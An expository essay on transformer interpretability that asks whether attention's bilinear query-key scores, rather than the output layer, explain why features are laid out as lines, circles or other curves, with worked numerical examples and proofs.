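# Attention's query-key scores as a source of linear features in transformers

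## What are linear features, and why does the output layer not settle where they come from?

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as a learned code for that token and changes as it passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from it through a linear map (multiplication by a matrix) and adds the result of its computation back in, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, are small neural networks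 that act on one token at a time and apply a non-linear step between reading and writing.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns a token's final vector into one score for each item in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. If "queen" scores 3 and "king" scores 1, then "queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "king". The logarithm of that ratio is the log-odds, here 3 − 1 = 2.

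A feature is a property of the input that these vectors encode, such as the sentiment of a review, the language of a text or the position of a token. The idea that models store features "linearly" goes back to word vectors in which king − man + woman lands near queen. It is now called the linear representation hypothesis, though papers do not all mean the same thing by the phrase. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

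### Three senses of "linear feature"

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. Three of the senses in use are relevant to attention, and small numerical examples can distinguish them.

The value of a one-directional feature is the distance along a single direction. Suppose a model with two-dimensional vectors stores a count n as (1, 0) + n · (0.6, 0.8). Counts of 0, 1 and 2 are then (1, 0), (1.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6), evenly spaced on a straight line. Adding (0.6, 0.8) raises the count by one whatever the current count is, which is why researchers can hope to steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream.

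A value is linearly decodable from a vector if some weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, plus a constant if needed, equals that value. Researchers test for this by fitting such a sum, called a linear probe. For example, if a quantity t is stored as (t, t²), the values 0, 1 and 2 sit at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), on a parabola. The weights (1, 0) recover t exactly, but the displacement that raises t by one depends on where it starts. The step from 0 to 1 is (1, 1), and the step from 1 to 2 is (1, 3).

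Even for a one-directional feature, the direction along which a model writes it can differ from the direction along which a probe reads it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model writes cat along (1, 0) and happy along (1, 1). A text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 then has the vector (5, 3). Reading cat with the weights (1, 0), its own direction, gives 5, because happy adds 3 to the result. The weights (1, −1) give the correct 2, because they are at right angles to happy's direction.

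Features stored along directions may not all be recoverable by weighted sums. Garg and colleagues prove that recovering them this way requires more coordinates than storing them does. Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. If the decoder can be any algorithm, a number of coordinates proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, but if it must be a weighted sum, the number has to grow almost with the square of k. This extra requirement is one reason to look for the part of the network that reads features linearly.

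The loosest use of "linear" covers feature curves, in which a quantity is encoded as a bent curve inside a subspace of a few dimensions. Suppose the seven days of the week sit at equal angles on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on round to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). No weighted sum of the two coordinates can increase by one with each day, because a sum that increases along one side of the circle decreases along the other. The weights (1, 0) do single out Monday, which scores 1 while every other day scores 0.62 or less.

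Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use them to do arithmetic on days and months. They call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. They still count it as linear in one respect, because it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Chris Olah took a similar view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). For him, the core of linearity is that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector scales its intensity, however many dimensions the feature has.

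Researchers disagree about whether the weekdays lie on a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues reported that the circle represents time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, instead found seven separate states, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early-layer vector around the fitted circle at constant speed, the model's behaviour changed in steps, hardly at all near each day and quickly in between. Adding a clock time to the prompt shifted a weekday's angle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and activations from natural text did not fill the gaps. The circular order of the seven points still needs an explanation, though the model may not use the arcs between them.

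### The account from the output layer

The best-developed explanation of linear features starts at the end of the network. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a next token y after a context x as proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the last vector and γ(y) is the unembedding's vector for y. In the log-odds of two tokens the softmax total cancels:

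$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the last vector is (2, 1) and the unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "queen" and (0, 1) for "king", the scores are 3 and 1, and the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are (2, 1) · (1, 0) = 2. By algebra, the log-odds between any two tokens, related or not, are linear in the last vector, whatever the model has learned.

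Gender is a direction only if the difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", and to all other such differences. Park and colleagues define a linearly represented concept this way and prove that one direction then predicts the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that varies from pair to pair. They found the required parallel structure in LLaMA-2 for a variety of concepts. But the theorem assumes parallel differences, so it doesn't explain why training should produce them.

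Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give a reason in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified model of language, a context fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token reveals them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. They first prove that if the learned log-odds for a concept are the same in all contexts that leave it open, the unembedding differences for that concept are parallel within the space that those contexts span. They acknowledge that this is a strong condition.

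Their second argument relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its error. A context that does settle the gender makes one token of each pair nearly impossible, and to push a probability towards zero the model must make a dot product very large. For each pair of tokens, this amounts to separating contexts that fix the concept at 1 from contexts that fix it at 0. Gradient descent on such a problem converges to the direction that separates the two sides by the widest margin. The two context vectors are the same for every pair, so the differences between paired tokens all converge to the same direction. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations of the fuller model with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, contexts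 and tokens that matched in concept were better aligned than ones that did not, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is a by-product of learning conditional probabilities and is not specific to an architecture. But their model has no intermediate layers. It gives every context and every token its own free vector, as in a lookup table. Their result therefore doesn't explain how intermediate layers arrange their representations, and it leaves open whether attention contributes to linear structure.

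Even at the last layer, the output objective leaves much of the geometry undetermined. Park and colleagues point out that multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final-layer vector by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all output probabilities unchanged. Parallel differences stay parallel under this change, but lengths and angles can change, so a circle can become an ellipse.

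The more serious limit is that both sets of theorems apply only to the vector that the unembedding multiplies, as Lee and colleagues stress. They establish nothing about the layers before the last, where experimenters tend to find the clearest linear structure. In a seven-layer model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, a linear probe at the fourth layer could tell "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. Probes for black against white reached only 62–75%, so the choice of feature matters as well. Probing and steering for sentiment peak in the middle layers and weaken towards the end. For six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, both methods worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The non-linear layouts in the survey, such as a spiral for numbers in two-digit addition, came most often from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list the reason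 for this pattern as an open problem.

I would be too quick to call the output-layer account refuted.

 

Layers add to the residual stream, so a direction written at layer 15 can persist to the end, where the unembedding reads it linearly. The training error at the output also shapes every layer. The late decline may only mean that the final layers overwrite general information with the identity of the next token. Lee and colleagues also warn that a probe can decode a feature that the network does not use. Still, if the unembedding alone made features linear, we would expect the effect to be strongest in the layers closest to it. This account also gives little reason for a feature that seldom decides between two next tokens, such as a token's position, to be linear.

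### What an attention head computes

The middle layers contain linear readers of their own. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own way of choosing which tokens to read from. The standard definition comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. The head multiplies the attending token's vector x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector x_j of each token it could attend to by a matrix W_K to get a key. The query-key score is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their number of coordinates, d_head:

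$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

A softmax over the candidate tokens turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head multiplies each attended vector by a pair of matrices, W_O W_V, takes the weighted average of the results and adds it to the attending token's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this route the OV circuit; a plainer name is the value path. The scores determine which tokens the head copies from, and the value path determines what it copies. Like the scores, the value path reads vectors linearly, so it is an alternative explanation for any layout that the scores might explain.

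In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) studies the score as a bilinear form, a function of two vectors that is linear in each while the other stays fixed. In a two-dimensional example, W_Q leaves its input unchanged and W_K has the rows (2, 0) and (1, −1). An attended token at (3, 1) then has the key (6, 2). For an attending token at (1, 2), the dot product is 1 · 6 + 2 · 2 = 10. Doubling either vector gives 20, but doubling both gives 40, so the score is not linear in the two together. If the attended token stays at (3, 1), the dot product for any attending vector (a, b) is 6a + 2b. This is a weighted sum, which is what a linear probe computes, with weights that come from the attended token. If the attending token stays at (1, 2) instead, the dot product for any attended vector (c, d) is 4c − 2d.

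A second candidate at (1, 0) would score 4. Dividing the two scores by √2 gives about 7.07 and 2.83, and the softmax then gives the first candidate 98.6% of the attention. The softmax is strongly non-linear, but it acts only after each score has been computed from the two vectors.

In real models, a rescaling step called layer normalisation usually comes before the read. Elhage and colleagues fold it into the matrices, up to a scale factor that varies with the input. Some models also use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys according to the distance between the two tokens. In O'Desky's formulation, the score at any fixed distance is still bilinear. A head also reads only a small part of the residual stream, since d_head is often 64 or 128 while the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of coordinates.

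Like the output layer, the score does not fully determine the geometry. Yao and colleagues note that in ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix and W_K by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged. The angles among a head's queries or keys can therefore change without changing the function the model computes. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q^T W_K, which acts directly on the residual stream, so a claim about layout has to apply to the residual stream.

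The hypothesis to test is that the way query-key scores use features, rather than any reward at the output, determines how a model lays out the features its attention relies on. A stronger version adds that certain kinds of score force the layout to be a line or a circle. The two accounts differ most clearly on features that guide attention but rarely decide between next tokens. The query-key account predicts a constrained layout for these features, while the output-layer theorems make no prediction about them.

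## What must a feature look like for an attention score to use it?

For an attending token x_i, a head gives each candidate x_j the score w · x_j, where w = W_K^T W_Q x_i / √d_head is the same for every candidate. The head therefore ranks candidates by how far they lie along the single direction w, which can differ between attending tokens.

Some models add constants to their queries and keys, or add a position vector to every token. O'Desky proves that any such score splits in exactly one way into a bilinear part, parts that are linear in one of the two vectors, and a constant. For a given attending token, the terms that don't involve the candidate add the same amount to every score, so the softmax cancels them. The rest of the score is a weighted sum of the entries in the candidate's vector.

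### The exclusive-or case

Suppose each candidate token has two yes-or-no features, stored as +1 or −1 in two coordinates. Exclusive-or is the property of having exactly one of them. The tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have this property, and the tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lack it. With weights (u, v), the four scores are:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, −1) | u − v |
| (−1, 1) | −u + v |
| (1, 1) | u + v |
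| (−1, −1) | −u − v |

The scores of the two mixed-sign tokens sum to zero, and so do the scores of the two same-sign tokens. If both mixed-sign tokens scored above both same-sign tokens, the first sum would exceed the second. So no query can produce that ranking, however large the model is.

Rotary position embedding complicates the proof because the weights depend on how far away each candidate is. A head could succeed in one arrangement by favouring the distances at which the mixed-sign tokens stand, but it cannot succeed in every arrangement. Suppose the mixed-sign tokens are A and B, the same-sign tokens are C and D, and there are two distances, near and far. The head would need to score A-near above C-far, A-far above C-near, B-near above D-far, and B-far above D-near. Adding these inequalities shows that the total score of A and B over both distances must exceed that of C and D. But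 the two pairs have equal sums at each distance, so their totals are equal, which is a contradiction.

A model has two ways around this. It can use two heads, one with weights (1, −1) and the other with (−1, 1), so that each gives its top score to one of the mixed-sign tokens. Or an earlier layer can compute the property and write it to a separate coordinate. In *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, Breslow (2026) writes each unit of a gated MLP, a common type of MLP layer, as a product of two linear functions of the same token, one of which first passes through an activation function σ. If one unit computes σ(a)·b and another computes σ(−a)·b, where a and b are the two features, the difference between the units is exactly ab, because σ(a) − σ(−a) = a for the usual activation functions (ReLU, SiLU and GELU). This product is −1 for the mixed-sign tokens and +1 for the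 others, so a later head that reads the new coordinate with weight −1 ranks all four tokens correctly.

The feature's layout therefore kept the attention score from using it, and a non-linear step before the head removed this obstacle. The same holds for any property of a single token that earlier layers can compute.

### Which values a head can single out

Many heads have to pick out one value from a range, such as the token exactly three places back. A query can score one value above all the others if and only if that value's key vector is a corner of the convex hull of the key vectors, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The corners are the points that are not weighted averages of the other points.

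The first half of the proof is that a key vector can't outscore all the others if it is a weighted average of them, because its score is the same weighted average of their scores. The other half concerns a key vector outside the convex hull of the rest. A flat surface separates it from them, and a query perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards that key vector's side, gives it the top score.

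Demeter, Kimmel and Downey proved the first half in 2020 for the output layer, where it means a model can never rank certain tokens first. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) followed up on their work. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) extended the result to attention.

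Four layouts show what the condition implies for a feature with values t:

| Layout | Weights that favour the value q | Resulting score of t | Values a query can single out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, (t, 0) | none, if q is in the middle | a multiple of t | the two ends |
| Parabola, (t, t²) | (2q, −1) | q² − (t − q)² | all |
| Circle, (cos t, sin t) | (cos q, sin q) | cos(t − q) | all |
| Simplex, one coordinate per value | 1 in coordinate q, 0 elsewhere | 1 if t = q, otherwise 0 | all |

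So if a model stores a count as a one-directional feature, a head can attend most to the largest or the smallest count present, but it can't prefer a count of 2 to both 1 and 3. In the parabola's row, the weights (2q, −1) lie on a straight line as q varies, so only the attended token's representation has to curve. But a token usually attends and receives attention with the same residual-stream vector, so that vector has to contain the curved representation too.

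Layer normalisation creates an exception by rescaling every vector to the same length before the head reads it. The vectors then lie on a sphere, where every point in a finite set is a corner of the set's convex hull. A straight line that misses the origin becomes an arc. For example, suppose the values −1, 0 and 1 are stored at (10, −1), (10, 0) and (10, 1). Scaled to length 1, the middle vector becomes (1, 0) and the outer two become about (0.995, ±0.0995). The weights (1, 0) now give the middle value the highest score, but only by 0.005, whereas the weights (0, 1) separate neighbouring values by about 0.1.

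Brody and colleagues tested the effect in a four-layer language model with only eight-dimensional vectors. Rescaling reduced the share of vectors that could never receive the top score from between 32% and 51% at each attention layer to zero. They expect the effect to matter less in large models, because in many dimensions a vector seldom falls inside the convex hull of the others. Their test also allows a query in any direction, whereas a real head first projects each vector through W_K into a smaller space, which can move a corner of the hull into the interior.

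### How much room a clear winner needs

A value at a corner can always get the highest score, but the margin may be tiny. On the weekday circle, with a query and key of length 1, the right day scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. With a hundred values on the circle, the neighbours score 0.998. For the head to give the right value about 150 times as much attention as either neighbour, the right value's score must be 5 higher. Ignoring the division by √d_head, the product of the query and key lengths must then be about 13 for seven values and about 2,500 for a hundred.

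Research on document search has studied the same trade-off, because a search engine that compares vectors also ranks documents by dot product. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n documents and require that, for every set of k of them, some query scores all k above the rest by at least 2γ. With vectors of length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

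$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof counts how many queries can fit on a sphere. Two queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points fit with that spacing. For 1,000 documents and γ = 0.1, being able to return any pair of documents requires at least 6 dimensions, and being able to return any set of 100 requires at least 135.

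If any lead is acceptable, however small, far fewer dimensions can be enough. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) uses the usual term, sign-rank, for the smallest dimension in which dot products separate relevant from irrelevant items. Four dimensions are enough to return any pair of documents from a collection of any size. One way to do this is to give each document its own angle t and store it as (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t). For a pair at angles a and b, the function −(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)) is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else, and apart from a constant it is a weighted sum of those four coordinates. Yet when Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly by gradient descent, they needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents. Training did not find the four-dimensional layout, so it isn't safe to assume that a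 model uses a circle just because that would take fewer dimensions.

### Any finite table of scores is possible

The converse question is which scores a head can produce if earlier layers may lay out the features as they like. List the attending values as rows and the attended values as columns, and write the desired score in each cell. Dot products can reproduce any such table, and the number of dimensions they need is the table's rank, the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. For example:

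| | Attended 1 | Attended 2 | Attended 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attending 1** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attending 2** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Attending 3** | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so the table's rank is 2. The queries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with the keys (5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0) give all nine scores. One dimension is not enough, because each score would then be one number per query times one number per key, and a table of such products has rank at most 1.

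With one-hot vectors, the construction works for any table of scores. Each value gets its own coordinate, which is 1 for that value and 0 for all others. If the table is the matrix of the bilinear form, the vectors for a and b select row a and column b, and the form returns the score in that cell. Adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the softmax output, so a head may need one dimension fewer than the table's rank.

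One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, so the vector for 3 does not lie between those for 2 and 4. An attention head can still use them to produce any scores, so bilinearity alone does not force a feature onto a line or a circle.

Each row of the score table gives the scores that one attending value assigns to all the attended values. The head computes that row as a weighted sum of the attended vector's coordinates, so every row is linearly decodable from the attended vector. For example, if a head scores mixed-sign tokens at 1 and same-sign tokens at −1, then the product ab must be linearly decodable from those tokens. The table doesn't constrain the rest of the vector. Deriving a particular curve from these decodable coordinates requires an assumption about the table, such as that its scores depend only on the difference between two positions.

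### What the head dimension limits

W_Q and W_K each map into d_head dimensions, so the rank of a head's score matrix W_Q^T W_K can't exceed d_head. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) attributed a limit on what attention can express to this restriction. They proposed setting each head's width to the input sequence length, n. A table of scores among n tokens has rank at most n, so a head of that width is wide enough for any such table.

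The bottleneck prevents narrow heads from computing some simple scores. One example, from *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025), is the plain dot product of two token vectors, which uses every coordinate of the residual stream. In the paper's experiments on in-context regression, where a model must infer a function from examples in its input, transformers failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension.

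A narrow head can use a one-hot layout, so the positions don't need to lie on a curve. For example, a head with dimension 128 might attend to the previous token in a text of 1,000 positions. It can't exactly produce a score table with 5 for the previous position and 0 everywhere else, because that table has rank 999. But it only needs to give the previous token the highest score. If the residual stream stores the positions as 1,000 linearly independent vectors, W_K can map each position to a random key of length 1 with 128 coordinates, and W_Q can map each position to the key of the position before it. The previous token then scores 1, and the next-highest score is typically about 0.3. This scheme uses 1,000 directions in the residual stream. A model may not be able to spare that many, but that is a limit on storage that the attention score doesn't impose.

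Wider heads help in practice when a model has to find information in long texts. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with the same number of attention parameters, divided among many narrow heads or a few wide ones. At 3 billion parameters, with one run per head size, the average score on a retrieval benchmark was 35.9 with 128-dimensional heads, 36.7 with 256 dimensions and 50.9 with 512. Scores on short-context tasks showed no clear trend.

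In smaller models with equal numbers of heads, widening only the queries and keys gave 37.8, while widening only the value path gave 31.3, no better than the narrow baseline. Results varied widely between runs, but the pattern fits a bottleneck in selecting which positions to attend to.

Tokui and colleagues also froze all the attention matrices before the last stage of training, which used long texts. During that stage, the models with narrow heads did not improve, while those with 512-dimensional heads gained 7.35 points. Because the attention matrices were frozen, the improvement had to come from the rest of the network, including the embeddings and MLPs. We would expect this if other layers adapt features to the heads that read them, but the experiment did not examine how any feature was laid out.

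### The rank of trained score matrices

If trained heads had score matrices of rank 1 or 2, every feature they read would have to fit into one or two directions. In September 2026, O'Desky measured these matrices for all 9,512 heads of fourteen open models, from a distilled GPT-2 to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, with head dimensions of 64, 80 or 128. A matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂, … give the strength of each of its independent directions, and the participation ratio summarises how many of them matter:

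$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

This measure is 2 for two equally strong directions, but only 1.22 for two directions with strengths of 3 and 1. The median across all heads was 48.5, and fewer than 1% fell below 2.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) similarly reports that every query and key matrix in GPT2-small has the full rank of 64.

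O'Desky also finds that in thirteen of the fourteen models, a four-number summary of each score matrix is close to the values that rank-one matrices take. The summary compares the matrix's symmetric part, which is unchanged when the two tokens swap roles, with its antisymmetric part, and compares the positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part. This result does not imply that the matrices have low rank, because a high-rank matrix can have nearly the same summary as a rank-one matrix. The participation ratios show that the trained matrices have high rank.

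Some of the structure follows from algebra. O'Desky proves that the symmetric part has exactly d_head positive and d_head negative eigenvalues for almost any choice of W_Q and W_K, as long as d_head is at most half the width of the residual stream. Training appears to strengthen the symmetric part, which made up a larger share of the matrix than in a random baseline for 76% to 99% of the heads, depending on the model. O'Desky measured the weights and left out layer normalisation. For the two models with rotary embedding, the measurements describe the score at distance zero.

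On actual text, heads use far fewer directions at a time. Wonsuk Lee's *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) compared the score matrices of five models with the scores they produced on 256-token passages from five books. In the median head, the matrix needed 38 to 75 components to reach 90% of its variance, depending on the model, while the scores needed only 2 to 11. The important directions changed with the passage, so no small, fixed set would work for all passages. Capturing 90% of the variance is also not enough to reproduce the attention pattern. With ten components, the approximate attention weights still differed from the true ones by a total of 0.31 to 0.46, out of a possible 2.

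A high-rank head can therefore read many features, each through a few directions. Neither set of measurements gives the rank of the part of the score that comes from a single feature, such as position or category. Researchers have to measure that rank separately.

### Who has argued that use determines layout

Elhage and others made the general argument in 2022, in a passage that Garg and colleagues quote. A typical layer applies a linear function and then a non-linear one, so a neuron in the next layer can "select" a feature in a single step if the feature is represented linearly, but not if it is represented non-linearly. They were writing about neurons, and they explained why features should be easy to read without claiming that features must form a line or a circle.

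No published work appears to claim that any feature a query-key score uses must lie along a line or a circle. The one-hot construction shows that this claim is false without further assumptions. The weaker claim that training with query-key scores tends to produce such layouts remains open.

The closest test is a small model in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026). It takes a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000 and outputs the largest so far. Each number has a learned vector with 128 coordinates. The query, key and value matrices are fixed to leave these vectors unchanged, so the score between two numbers is the dot product of their vectors divided by √128.

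Each number can also attend to itself. When 3 attends to 3 and 7, the vector for 3 must have a larger dot product with the vector for 7 than with itself, so larger numbers need longer vectors. Hindupur and colleagues prove that if each number must beat the one below it by a set ratio, the shortest vectors that do so lie on a ray, a straight line running out from the origin. But if all the vectors lay on a ray, the model couldn't identify which number won. Its output layer has no constant terms, so moving out along the ray multiplies all the output scores by the same factor and the same answer always comes first, which is why the vectors need some component off the ray.

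The trained vectors had both parts. One direction accounted for 70% of their variance and nearly all the variation in the attention scores, and the vectors' position along it increased almost steadily with the number. The remainder formed a curve and identified the number. Hindupur and colleagues then replaced each part of a number's vector separately with the same part of a larger number's vector. Replacing the part along the ordered direction made the model treat the number as larger at 40% of the relevant positions and changed which number it reported at under 1%. Replacing the remainder changed the reported number at 92% of positions and the ordering at under 3%.

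When the model was given a different output layer, the main direction still held 69.3% of the variance. When its attention scores were instead based on the distance between two vectors, the main direction held 2.7% and no longer followed the order of the numbers, though the model still reached 96.3% accuracy. In this model, the ordered direction therefore depends on how attention scores are computed and hardly at all on the output layer.

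The experiment does not isolate bilinearity, though. The squared distance between x and y is |x|² − 2x·y + |y|², so the altered score is still a dot product, with a penalty for long candidates. The penalty stops the model from ranking numbers by vector length, because each number now gets its highest score with itself. The theorem about the ray also concerns the shortest possible vectors, and nothing in the training penalised length.

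*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that a full-sized language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compares numbers largely by using linear directions, even though it represents them on a curve. This result fits the convex-hull condition. Choosing the larger of two numbers only requires selecting the one farther along a line, so comparison does not explain why the curve is there.

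## When does the score force a line or a circle?

One-hot vectors can produce any table of scores, so a constraint on the layout has to come from the table itself. For token position there is an obvious candidate. A head that looks for the previous token should score position 9 from position 10 exactly as it scores position 99 from position 100. Such a score is shift-invariant: for an attending token at position i and an attended token at position j, it equals f(i − j) for some function f. The head computes it as a dot product of a query that depends on i and a key that depends on j:

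$$q(i)\cdot k(j) = f(i-j)$$

If the queries and keys have a fixed number of coordinates, r, but the text can be any length, only a short list of functions f is possible, and the key coordinates must come from the same list.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) assume that the products of position vectors inside a model are shift-invariant. The assumption is part of their theory of when transformers can handle texts longer than the ones they trained on. They note that a model could give the same outputs wherever a passage stands without meeting this requirement, and they call it a substantive condition, though a natural one.

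### From differences to exponential polynomials

Let positions run over all whole numbers, and hold the attending position fixed at i. Its scores form a row, f(i − j) for every j, and this row is a weighted sum of the r key coordinates. The row for i + 1 contains the same numbers moved along by one place. All rows are weighted sums of the same r coordinates, so at most r of them can be independent, and some combination of r + 1 consecutive rows is zero everywhere. In other words, there are numbers c₀, …, c_r, not all zero, such that for every distance d

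$$c_0 f(d) + c_1 f(d+1) + \dots + c_r f(d+r) = 0$$

Each value of f therefore follows from at most r values before it. For example, a wave that advances by 30° per token, f(d) = cos(30° · d), has the values 1, 0.866, 0.5 and 0 at distances 0 to 3. It satisfies f(d + 2) = 1.732 · f(d + 1) − f(d), so f(2) = 1.732 · 0.866 − 1 = 0.5.

To solve such an equation, try f(d) = μ^d. This turns it into a polynomial equation for μ with at most r roots. A root of 1 gives a constant, any other positive root gives exponential growth or decay, and a pair of complex roots gives a sine wave, which may grow or shrink. If a root occurs twice, d · μ^d is also a solution, and if it occurs three times, so is d² · μ^d. A double root at 1 therefore gives a straight line and a triple root a parabola. Every solution is a sum of terms like these, which makes f an exponential polynomial:

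$$f(d) = \sum_k p_k(d)\,\mu_k^{\,d}, \qquad \text{where each } p_k \text{ is a polynomial}$$

Tullio Levi-Civita proved this in 1913 for functions with continuous derivatives, and later mathematicians extended it to other domains, including whole numbers. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (Lian, 2026) applies it to position encodings in which position enters the score through powers of an m × m matrix A, so that f(d) = uᵀA^d w. The recurrence then follows from the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which states that every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation. Lian states the result for distances of at least m, because an eigenvalue of zero can add terms that vanish within the first m steps.

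The same restriction holds for the part of the key that affects the head's scores. We can choose queries at positions i₁, i₂ and so on whose weighted sums give all the other queries. The dot products of k(j) with the chosen queries then determine every score the token at j can receive. These dot products are f(i₁ − j), f(i₂ − j) and so on, which are exponential polynomials in j. As j increases, this part of the key therefore moves along a line, a circle, a parabola or another curve from the list. The argument determines the curve only up to an invertible linear map.

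Equivalently, one fixed matrix S maps each key to the next, so k(j) = S^j k(0). O'Desky also derives powers of a single matrix, but from a different premise that covers scores that depend on token content. In that setting, each distance d has its own bilinear form, and a linear map T_d turns the form for distance 0 into the form for distance d. If applying T_d and then T_e is the same as applying T_(d+e), then T_d = S^d, where S = T₁. The proof is by induction on d and does not require S to be a rotation.

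### A line: preferring recent tokens

The simplest positional preference is a penalty of m for each step back, which gives a key at position j the score −m(i − j) for a query at position i. This expands to −mi + mj. The softmax cancels −mi because it is the same for every key. A head can compute the remaining term, mj, from a single key coordinate that increases by equal steps with position.

Suppose m = 0.5 and the attending token is at position 10. The tokens at positions 8, 9 and 10 have penalties of −1, −0.5 and 0. If the head uses 0.5 · j instead, their scores are 4, 4.5 and 5. Both versions give the three tokens 18.6%, 30.7% and 50.6% of the attention. The attention pattern is shift-invariant even though the raw score 0.5 · j is not. The theorem still applies to these scores, because adding a constant coordinate to the key restores the missing term.

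ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, has this penalty built in. *Train Short, Test Long*, the paper that introduced it, has no position vectors at all. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) instead adds a fixed penalty after the dot product of query and key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} - m\,(i-j)$$

The slope m stays fixed during training. *FlashBias* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) computes the term i − j faster by using its rank-2 form, the dot product of (1, i) and (−j, 1). Dropping the part that depends only on i leaves the single coordinate j.

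If a head reads position through a single key coordinate and its preferences depend only on distance, that coordinate must change in one of two ways. Either it changes by equal steps, which gives a line, or each step is a constant multiple of the one before, as in 1, 2, 4, 8.

### A circle: looking back a fixed number of steps

A line can favour only the most recent or the most distant token. To favour the token exactly c steps back, a head can use a circle. Place the key for position j at the angle wj, and the query for position i at the angle w(i − c). The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

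$$\big(\cos w(i-c),\, \sin w(i-c)\big)\cdot\big(\cos wj,\, \sin wj\big) = \cos\big(w(i-j-c)\big)$$

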